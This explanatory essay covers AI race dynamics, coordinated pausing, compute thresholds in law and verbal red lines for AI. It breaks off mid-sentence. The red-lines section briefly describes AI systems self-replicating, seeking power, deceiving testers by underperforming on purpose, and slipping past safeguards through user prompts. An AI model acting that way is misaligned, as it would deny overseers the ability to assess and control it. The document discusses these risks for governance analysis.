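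People may also race for reasons that don't appear in a payoff table. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk of at most 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Participants' choices depended on the size of that risk, their opponent's behaviour, their own early choices and the fear of falling behind. Only the player who chose unsafe development bore the risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat a shared disaster.

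Writers on competition between states disagree in much the same way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for the United States racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the other country does. It disputes the payoffs, arguing that racing increases the danger to the racer and makes the opponent more likely to race.

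*Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a report that avoids the question by considering only world leaders who would prefer to pause if they were confident that others were pausing, or that they would detect cheating reasonably soon. Under the report's plan, factories would stop making chips suitable for training advanced models and make chips that can only run approved ones. The plan could show how to keep a pause going among governments already in a stag hunt, but it is not evidence that governments are in one.

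### Two lines that favour different firms

Even developers who all want restraint may disagree about its form. Askell and colleagues warn that an unclear agreement may leave companies with no bright line to respond to. There may also be two bright lines. Suppose firm A prefers a cap on the computing power used in training, and firm B prefers a cap on what models may do unsupervised. If both observe the computing cap, A gets 5 and B gets 3. If both observe the other cap, A gets 3 and B gets 5. If they observe different caps, each sees the other as a cheat, the deal collapses and both get 2.

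This is the battle of the sexes with different payoffs. Each firm would do better to accept the other's line than to reach no agreement, but many pairs in the lottery experiments had the same incentive to agree and still ran out of time.

A lopsided line is also harder to keep. If crossing alone is still worth 5 to a firm that gets away with it and 2 to one that is caught, the expected value of crossing is 5 − 3q, where q is the chance that the firm's rival catches it. A firm that gets only 3 from holding will therefore cross unless q is above 2/3. If the line were worth 4 to each firm, q would only have to be above 1/3. Developers therefore have a practical reason, apart from fairness, to prefer an even-handed line.

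### Coordinated pausing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking every developer to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. No developer paused. Felstead, a legal researcher, thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

Later that year Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a test result, instead of an appeal, would start the pause.

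1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Developers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

A failed test gives everybody the same signal at the same time, which is hard to achieve when each company judges the danger for itself. The developer that failed also has less to lose by stopping, because its rivals stop too. But it has the strongest reason to hide the result, and companies would still have to agree on which models count as similar. How well the scheme handles these problems depends on what binds the companies to it, and Alaga and Schuett offered four versions. The last column gives Felstead's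 view of each under American antitrust law, which protects competition.

| Version | What binds the developers | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Public pressure only | Little, because there is no agreement |
| **Pausing agreement** | Their promises to one another | High |
| **Shared auditor** | Each one's contract with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers pauses | Lower, but one firm's failure still halts another's work |
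| **Legal requirement** | A statute | Largely none |

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A promise to stop developing and releasing products looks a lot like such an agreement. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, safety might not count as one. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Act.

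Felstead points out that features such as firm commitments, verification and penalties would make a pause effective but would also prove that an agreement existed. Developers might coordinate without an agreement if each decided for itself to stop at a well-known danger threshold, as some credit card banks did with price ceilings. But they would then lack the verification that stability depends on in the worked example.

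AI companies might win such a case. Felstead accepts that a court could treat catastrophic risks differently, but a company's lawyers must consider years of litigation and triple damages. Just Security, which covers national security law, reports that in-house lawyers don't find the law clear enough even to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission began to respond in February 2026 by asking for comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors. In July a Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), proposed an exemption for companies that share information or make agreements solely to reduce certain AI security risks, such as hidden backdoors and manipulated training data. The exemption would not obviously cover an agreement to pause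 because a model had become too capable.

### Stopping first

A developer can stop on its own without an agreement. In autumn 2026, the American writer Scott Alexander argued against demanding this in an essay called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, under which companies, their employees and whole countries should stop "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

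Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause, but he thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore wants to protect a fallback, Plan C, in which the companies most serious about alignment (making AI do what people intend) stay ahead of the others. As Vitalik Buterin describes the plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), those companies would widen their lead, pause among themselves when AI is about to become really dangerous, and spend the time they had gained on safety. They would release their AI just before the others caught up.

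The argument assumes that the less careful companies will keep going whatever anyone else does. Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. Decker thinks that companies can take burdensome precautions only if they have a lead, and that if the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied that a company needn't stop for good. It could announce that it had stopped capability research, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if its rivals didn't follow. He assumed that rivals might respond, and that the company could find out whether they would without losing too much.

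In the worked example, two developers get 2 each if both race. One that stops for good gets 4 if its rival follows and 0 if it doesn't, so stopping is the better choice if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to follow. If the developer can instead resume early enough to end up with 1.5 when the rival doesn't follow, that threshold falls to 20 per cent. The prospect of its return also gives the rival more reason to join the pause. The rival would get 5 by racing on alone if the other developer stopped for good, but might get only 2.5 before the race resumed, which is less than the 4 it would get by joining. This works only if the pause is short enough for the developer to recover and long enough for rivals to notice it and decide whether to join.

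Alexander's supporters could say that companies should promise to stop if the others do. A company that would stop unconditionally should also accept this weaker promise, so it seems easier to get. Irving disagrees, because to keep a conditional promise, a company has to decide whether its rivals have really stopped, or would stop if it did. It has to act on ambiguous evidence and an argument from game theory, which companies tend not to do. An order to stop a training run is much simpler, and the company can define the pause to suit how its teams are organised.

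Conditional promises can also fail if two companies each promise to stop once the other has, because both can keep their word and race forever. Irving's plan avoids this by having one of them stop first. It only partly avoids the problem of ambiguous evidence, because that company must later judge whether the others have followed. Rivals may also find it hard to recognise or copy a pause that a company defines around its own teams, so Irving wants the company to bring its definition closer to theirs over time.

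Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A may fail and that much of the hope then lies with Plan C. He disagrees about side effects, expecting reasonable forms of unilateral stopping to help Plan C on balance, though he is unsure. He also thinks people who quit a leading company while raising the alarm clearly make a difference. So he relies less on rival companies following suit directly than on the public and politicians changing the conditions under which all the companies operate.

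Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that rivals can reason the same way Alexander does. If every developer believes it is the careful one, each has the same excuse to speed up. Buterin asks people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. This rule is close to team reasoning, and it is open to Gilbert's objection about Sally and Joe, because a developer still needs some reason to think the others are following the same rule.

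In his answer to Buterin, which appears in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says he does want a mutual pause first and, failing that, a pause among the most careful companies. But if both attempts fail, he doesn't think the better side should surrender, which he compares to a country giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace replies with a different analogy, in which a Mexican government has disrupted a drug cartel's plan to overthrow it and must decide what to do about a second militia that was arming to seize power before the cartel could. The analogies differ on whether anybody could restrain all the developers at once, because Pace's government might be able to stop both militias, while Alexander's countries have no authority above them.

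The American government faces the same choice. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the government should pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Lifland would have research resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build the most powerful AI first.

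Amodei has nevertheless slowed his own company down. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay shows that a company will give up some of its lead without a promise from anyone else. But it is a weak test of whether rivals would follow, because Amodei based the decision on Anthropic's own standards for security and alignment, and a competitor that kept training would not have broken any understanding.

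## Training-compute thresholds, from 2023

Developers who wanted to stop together would need a line that each could recognise and check. The line governments have used most is an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, this was the first compute threshold in operation. Other governments have since adopted their own, which gives some evidence of whether a number can become a focal point.

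### Counting the operations

A language model learns by predicting text that its developer has split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about six operations for every parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Two of the six go into making the prediction and four into working out how to correct it. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

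Training a model with one trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶, operations. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives the same figure. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the calculation includes only those.

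The other method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) uses it to estimate what a developer would have to spend to reach each threshold. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ would then take 35 million chip-hours, or 72 days on 20,000 chips. It would cost about $104 million, including an allowance for bugs and failed runs. Reaching 10²⁵ would cost a tenth as much.

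Neither method determines which operations to include. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend counting only pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from a large body of data. The EU's AI Act also counts other work to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

### Five thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
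|---|---|---|---|
| **US executive order (2023)** | Above 10²⁶ | Developers tell the government about their training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| **EU AI Act (2024)** | Above 10²⁵ | Providers notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| **California's SB 53 (2025)** | Above 10²⁶ | Large developers publish safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks | Enacted September 2025 |
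| **South Korea's AI Basic Act** | 10²⁶ or more | Operators may have to plan for risks and protect users | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Above 10²⁶ | Much the same as in California, but with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | Takes effect January 2027 |

The American order also had a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A model above the European threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can try to show that it doesn't. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

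Later laws copied earlier ones. California's first attempt, SB 1047, set two conditions: the federal figure of 10²⁶ and a training cost of more than $100 million. The governor vetoed it in 2024, but its successor, SB 53, kept the 10²⁶ figure. New York's legislators passed a bill in 2025 with the same two conditions, then dropped the cost condition to match California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version replaced much of the bill's text with California's. South Korea's government cited the American standard of 10²⁶ as one foreign precedent for its own figure, even though President Trump had already revoked the federal order.

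### Why 10²⁶ and 10²⁵

Heim and Koessler explain the two thresholds by comparing them with the largest models of mid-2024, which had taken between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations to train. The American order was meant for models above that range, which nobody had yet built. The EU wanted to cover the most advanced existing models, since the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed theirs. GPT-4 (2.2 × 10²⁵) and Gemini 1.5 (5 × 10²⁵) were above the European threshold but not the American one, and Claude 2 (3.9 × 10²⁴) was below both, according to estimates in *Data-Centric AI Governance*.

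Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, gave a similar reason for California's figure. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press report from 2024, quotes him as saying that 10²⁶ was a clear way to exempt models already known to be incapable of causing critical harm. Supporters of SB 53, quoted in a California Legislature bill analysis, argued instead that the figure would cover only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

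These are reasons for choosing an order of magnitude, but they don't show that anything dangerous begins at 10²⁶. *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the figure arbitrary. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, found "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a measure of risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute defended compute as the best measure available. The thresholds have the same weakness as the 2°C limit, because a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations has no reason to think the operations beyond 10²⁶ make it dangerous.

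### Do the numbers work as focal points?

Powers of ten stand out as round numbers, and all five laws use one as a threshold. But roundness doesn't determine which power to choose. Schelling's respondents had the same problem when they named a sum of money.

*Schelling points in the AGI policy space* objects to compute limits because people can ask why a ban on training should start at one number of operations and not another, and each company can argue for a number that suits it. "Shut it all down" leaves nothing to adjust. The essay allows that a number could still become a Schelling point once enough people treat it as one.

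Among American lawmakers, 10²⁶ has come close to being a focal point. President Trump's June 2026 order uses no compute figure. Instead, according to DLA Piper (2026), officials are to set the threshold through a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball suspected officials were keeping the threshold secret to hide their failure to agree on anything better than 10²⁶. This was only a guess, but it shows which number an informed observer expected officials to fall back on. Whatever they choose, a secret threshold can't serve as a focal point for rivals who don't know what it is.

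However, lawmakers had an easy coordination problem. New York gave up little by adopting California's definition, and companies find one definition easier to follow than two. Lawmakers could also read each other's laws before writing their own, so their agreement shows the influence of precedent more than tacit coordination.

People who want an actual ceiling on training agree much less. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, four of which would make training illegal above a set amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷, so two proposals drawn at random would match one time in six. Clark estimates that the lowest ceiling would allow a training run costing about $1 million and the highest one costing about $1 billion. Precedent has had some influence here too, since *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025),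 a proposal for a pause, cites the European and former American thresholds in making its case.

None of the five laws caps training compute. A developer that passes 10²⁶ operations has to do more testing and paperwork, but hasn't broken the law or any promise to its rivals. The laws therefore provide no evidence that developers would stop at a number. Rivals trying to agree on a limit would also have two well-known figures to choose from, and a company that had already passed 10²⁵ would have reason to argue for 10²⁶. The lower figure could be hard to defend because the two differ only in degree.

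A stronger argument for compute thresholds is that compute can be measured. Heim and Koessler point out that developers plan large runs carefully and can estimate the total compute before they start. A company that rents out chips can check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the model or its data. Inspectors can also catch a breach in time more easily if they can check a threshold during training than if they have to wait until the model exists. But they would still need access to the data centres of companies that own their chips.

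### How a threshold drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. If efficiency improves threefold a year, performance that took 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. After three years it takes about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold as well.

In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated, from language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The rate is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The table shows how many operations would later match the performance of a training run that originally used 10²⁶ operations.

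| Compute needed halves every | Yearly improvement | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14 months** | 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| **8 months** | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| **5 months** | 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²³ |

Those data end before developers began to rely heavily on newer training methods, so the present rate could be outside this range. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a model trained three years later would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ while performing as well as one that had originally reached it.

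Computing is also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the two trends would cut the cost of matching Clark's $104 million model to about $6 million in two years.

Meanwhile, developers have used their savings to train larger models, so more models cross any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year, but it also misses more models whose capabilities would once have required enough compute to cross it.

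Three techniques further weaken the link between training compute and capability. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Heim and Koessler did not count training done after pre-training, partly because it usually took only about 1 per cent as much compute. Developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and as many again for reinforcement learning. California counts both, so the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is above its threshold. The same model would be well below that threshold under Heim and Koessler's method, which counts only the pre-training.

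Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, creates a different gap. If the larger model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the smaller one takes 5 × 10²⁴, the smaller one is below every threshold in the table of laws even though it has gained some of the larger one's abilities. New York's original bill covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but the final version followed California's definition. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, one of the two proposals for a ceiling of 10²⁷, would add the larger model's training to the smaller one's total.

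Developers can also get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to its training compute. Aguirre would therefore also limit how fast an AI system runs to 10²⁰ operations a second, about what 50,000 H100 chips can do at full speed. This would close one gap in a training-compute threshold, but rivals would have to agree on a second number.

### Updating the number

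Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, but argue that a threshold should be only a first filter, which picks out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what a model can do would then determine which precautions its developer must take. A filter can be rough if its mistakes do little harm, and including a harmless model leads only to some unnecessary testing. The defence is weaker for dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because the filter gives nobody a reason to examine them.

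Regulators could reduce that risk by updating the number, but it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better efficiency is a reason to lower it. There is reason to raise it if the models above it turn out to be safe, or if it covers too many small companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher European threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission can change the figure without reopening the whole Act, and Pinsent Masons reported that the success of the Chinese AI app DeepSeek had already led policymakers to consider changing it. But according to Bertuzzi (2026), the Commission still hadn't committed to an update in April 2026, although dozens of models were about to cross the threshold.

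California made its compute threshold harder to change. SB 1047 would have let a new state body set the threshold from 2027. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers the bill covered, but a California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators replaced this power with annual recommendations to the Legislature.

A regulator that uses a compute threshold as a filter can change the number with little loss, because companies can look up the new figure and don't have to guess it. Rival states have no shared regulator, and each revision would reopen their argument over the exponent. Much of the appeal of 10²⁶ comes from other governments having already used it, and a new figure would lack that precedent. Keeping 10²⁶ preserves the precedent but lets developers build increasingly capable models below the threshold.

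Setting the threshold by formula could avoid repeated negotiations. Heim and Koessler suggest tying it to the training compute of the model that used the most, or to a tenth of that amount. This would suit a filter, but a limit set this way would rise whenever someone trained a model with more compute. They also consider "effective compute", which adjusts for gains in efficiency, but advise regulators against it for now because it is hard to measure and may require access to company secrets. Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would also reflect both better methods and larger runs, but nobody can measure it before training starts.

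Another possible rule is that no training run may be larger than the largest so far. It stands out because it preserves the status quo and doesn't require anyone to choose an exponent. But rivals would have to disclose the size of their largest runs, and companies behind the leader could still catch up. Training would also keep getting more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of the permitted size would, after two years, achieve as much as one nine times as large today.

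## Red lines stated in words, from 2023

A red line stated in words names an act or a capability instead of a quantity. "No gas" and "no nuclear weapons" worked this way, and neither gave the parties an obvious way to ask for a little more. Such a line can still fail if the parties interpret it differently or can't tell when somebody has crossed it. Since 2023, scientists, companies and governments have proposed or accepted such lines for AI.

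### The pause letter and the Beijing statement

The March 2023 pause letter drew the line at "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released about a week earlier. GPT-4 was a natural landmark because everybody in the field knew it and no company had publicly surpassed it.

The line was hard to apply, though. OpenAI hadn't disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute, so other companies could only guess whether a planned training run would exceed them. They also had no agreed way to measure how powerful a model was, and a model might be better than GPT-4 at mathematics and worse at writing. The line also favoured companies that were behind. OpenAI would have had to stop at once, while a rival with a weaker model could have kept training until it matched GPT-4.

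A year later, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on a statement setting out five red lines. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They signed as individuals, so the statement didn't commit any company or government.

| Subject | What no AI system should do |
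|---|---|
| **Replication and improvement** | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance |
| **Power** | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence |
| **Weapons** | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions |
| **Cyberattacks** | Be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm |
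| **Deception** | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross the other four lines |

Four of the five lines depend on a word of degree, such as "unduly" or "substantially". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, uses the line on power to show why this matters. A persuasive answer gives a system a little influence over the reader, and a system may seek more computing power just to finish a harmless task. The essay suggests asking whether an action leaves the system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This test is more specific, but people can still disagree about what is substantial.

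According to the essay, self-replication is easier to define because copying involves actions that an observer can identify. Self-improvement is harder to define because companies now use AI heavily to develop its successors, and their staff could say that they had approved all of that work.

The Beijing lines also combine acts and capabilities. An act may leave traces, such as an unauthorised copy of a model on a server, but a capability can stay hidden until somebody tests for it. Even then, a system able to deceive its testers could do badly on purpose. The line on deception addresses this problem, but a system good enough at deception could cross it undetected.

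The essay also distinguishes forbidden uses of AI, which restrict people, from forbidden behaviours, which restrict how developers design it. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance still allows a model to be capable of surveillance, while the matching behavioural line requires the model to refuse to track the neighbours even if its owner asks it to as part of a home security task. The behavioural line is sharp because one successful request would prove a breach. But users keep finding prompts that get past models' safeguards, and the essay concludes that developers of many current language models probably can't show that their models would stay within the line. Strict enforcement would therefore rule out products that companies already sell. That makes the line harder to accept than one at the status quo, which each side can keep to by doing nothing new.

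### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The number of signatories later rose to 20, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Separately, 27 countries and the EU pledged to identify thresholds that developers should not cross without effective safeguards.

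None of these promises set a threshold, and each company wrote its own. The thresholds in force in 2025 differed most clearly on AI that speeds up AI research.

| Company | Threshold for faster AI research | Speed-up it implies |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Fivefold |
| **Anthropic** | Two years of average progress, at the rate of 2018 to early 2024, in one year | Twofold |
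| **Google DeepMind** | Progress substantially faster than in the past | No figure |

If AI tripled the pace of progress, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, and people could argue about whether it crossed Google DeepMind's. The comparison is rough because OpenAI and Anthropic measured progress differently. OpenAI also had an earlier trigger, a superhuman AI research scientist, but someone would have to judge what counts as superhuman.

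A sustained speed-up also takes time to confirm. A company that moved five times as fast for three months would have made progress that used to take 15 months before anyone could be sure it had crossed OpenAI's threshold. Only people inside the company could easily tell, but rivals need to learn of a breach in time to respond.

OpenAI and Anthropic were closer on biological weapons. Both asked whether a model would give significant help to people with only basic technical training. That suggests companies can converge on a description of a danger, perhaps because they consult the same experts. They would still have to agree on which test results show significant help.

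### Policies of about five words

Few people outside the companies could recite these thresholds. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* argues that a message meant to coordinate a large number of people can be only about five words long. People pass on slightly different versions of what they heard, as in the game of Telephone, and those with something to gain change it in their own favour. If the policy is a Schelling point, someone who hears a garbled version can still work out what everyone else is coordinating on. "Shut it all down" passes this test, but "Shut it all down if we see evidence of unprompted deception and power-seeking" fails because listeners can choose what to count as evidence.

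The essay compares four policies and predicts that the last two in the table will beat the others, because those two become more attractive as more people support them.

| Policy | What it asks for | Why support might grow |
|---|---|---|
| **Shut it all down** | Governments halt research on AI smarter than people | It is easy to understand, and people remember the ban on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer |
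| **Effective accelerationism** | Developers build fast, with little regulation | Supporting it is fun and profitable |
| **We must beat China** | The United States wins the race | American efforts to win give China more reason to race |
| **Only one org** | A single organisation may do AGI research | Countries that have joined can put pressure on those that haven't |

These examples give the theory mixed support. The essay accepts that effective accelerationism has no coherent set of beliefs, so at least one of the four has spread without a fixed wording. "We must beat China" may unite Americans, but the US and China can't both adopt it. "Only one org" doesn't specify which organisation, and the two governments would each have reason to name one of their own.

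The essay also denies that "Shut it all down" reinforces itself in the same way. That is right if the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, where each country does better by continuing whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, though, each country that stops makes stopping more attractive to the others, provided they can see that it has stopped.

One commenter objects that the essay gets the order wrong. They argue that a set of ideas usually spreads first, because it suits what some group already believes and is easy to keep in mind, and people then start coordinating around it "without much reflection". If so, a campaigner can't create a focal point just by choosing a wording with no adjustable parts. The history of 10²⁶ supports the objection, since lawmakers copied it after a prominent government had used it, even though the exponent was adjustable. Clear wording may still affect which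 popular ideas rivals can turn into an agreement.

The five-word limit probably matters less to negotiators. Another reader suggests that politicians can handle more nuance with advisers' help. The ban on CFCs had a simple slogan, but the treaty behind it, the Montreal Protocol, was complicated and set schedules for phasing out different substances.

### The two calls of 2025

On 22 September 2025 more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They included Nobel laureates and former heads of state, and they urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. The text described the dangers of AI but didn't specify any red lines, and examples appeared only in an accompanying Q&A.

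Critics in an online discussion said the lines were the central question. Charbel-Raphael Segerie, one of the organisers, answered that even the core team was unsure how to word them. He thought some candidate wordings were worse than nothing, and that including a specific line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". The organisers also left out the word "extinction", because most heads of state and organisations would have refused to sign a text that used it. They wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead. Some of the team had expected to finish the project within ten days of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but it took seven months.

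One critic saw no "particular schelling threshold" for dangerous AI. Segerie replied that regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants don't have one either. They choose an acceptable chance of catastrophe, such as 1 in 10,000 a year. He didn't care if the number gained or lost a zero, as long as there was a limit. A technical body could do the same for AI and update its definitions as the science improved. The analogy works if governments have already given such a body authority over every developer. Without that authority, rivals have to guess which arbitrary limit the others will observe, so it matters a lot which limit stands out.

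Bengio presented the call to the UN Security Council that same week, and several governments argued for red lines of their own. China wanted to prevent lethal autonomous weapons "that operate without human intervention". France said that no weapon operating without any human control should make life-or-death decisions. The United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI, although President Trump had proposed using AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. The campaign helped to put red lines on the diplomatic agenda, but by early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement it called for.

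In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which took the opposite approach and named one thing to prohibit. The signatories wanted no one to develop superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, had not signed when it was published.

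"No superintelligence" is short enough to repeat accurately, but it is hard to apply. The statement described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Developers could be sure that a system met this description only after building it, and each smaller advance would look much like the last. Segerie considers the term "very blurry" and sees a substantial risk that developers will approach superintelligence so gradually that nobody stops them.

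The label became even less precise in September 2026, when the White House began using "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. Under that usage, a ban on super intelligence could include chatbots.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The line is short and marks a difference in kind, since either a human or a machine makes the decision. It covers only that decision, so a military could still use AI to detect missiles or recommend targets, and a false warning from such a system might influence the person in control. Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command system, so a breach would be hard to detect, but neither has much reason to cross the line.

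The two governments put less in writing after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains the same two items but uses the term "Super Intelligence". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text kept "AI".

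Neither text forbids anything. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's own account went a little further and included a proposal by Xi that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety while announcing a voluntary accord among American companies (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

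When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi said that China and the United States should ensure AI always remained under human control, according to Xinhua. This was Xi's position, not a joint commitment. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The most specific claim came from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

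- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These three versions are different red lines. Suppose an officer launches a swarm of drones, which then choose their own targets. That breaks the first version, because each choice of target is a military decision, but it satisfies the third, because a human took part in the launch. Whether the second allows it depends on whether the attack is a major action and how much freedom a weapon must have to count as autonomous. Bessent may have meant the same thing each time, but an army that wanted to comply would have to know which version the other side was following.

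Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. China might accept all three versions, since it expressed a similar view at the Security Council. But the other side can rely little on one official's spoken account.

### Preparing red lines before a crisis

If governments won't accept sharp lines now, they might do so after a disaster. This is the premise of Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. They think binding agreement is close to impossible under present conditions, and recommend preparing for the moment when a crisis changes them:

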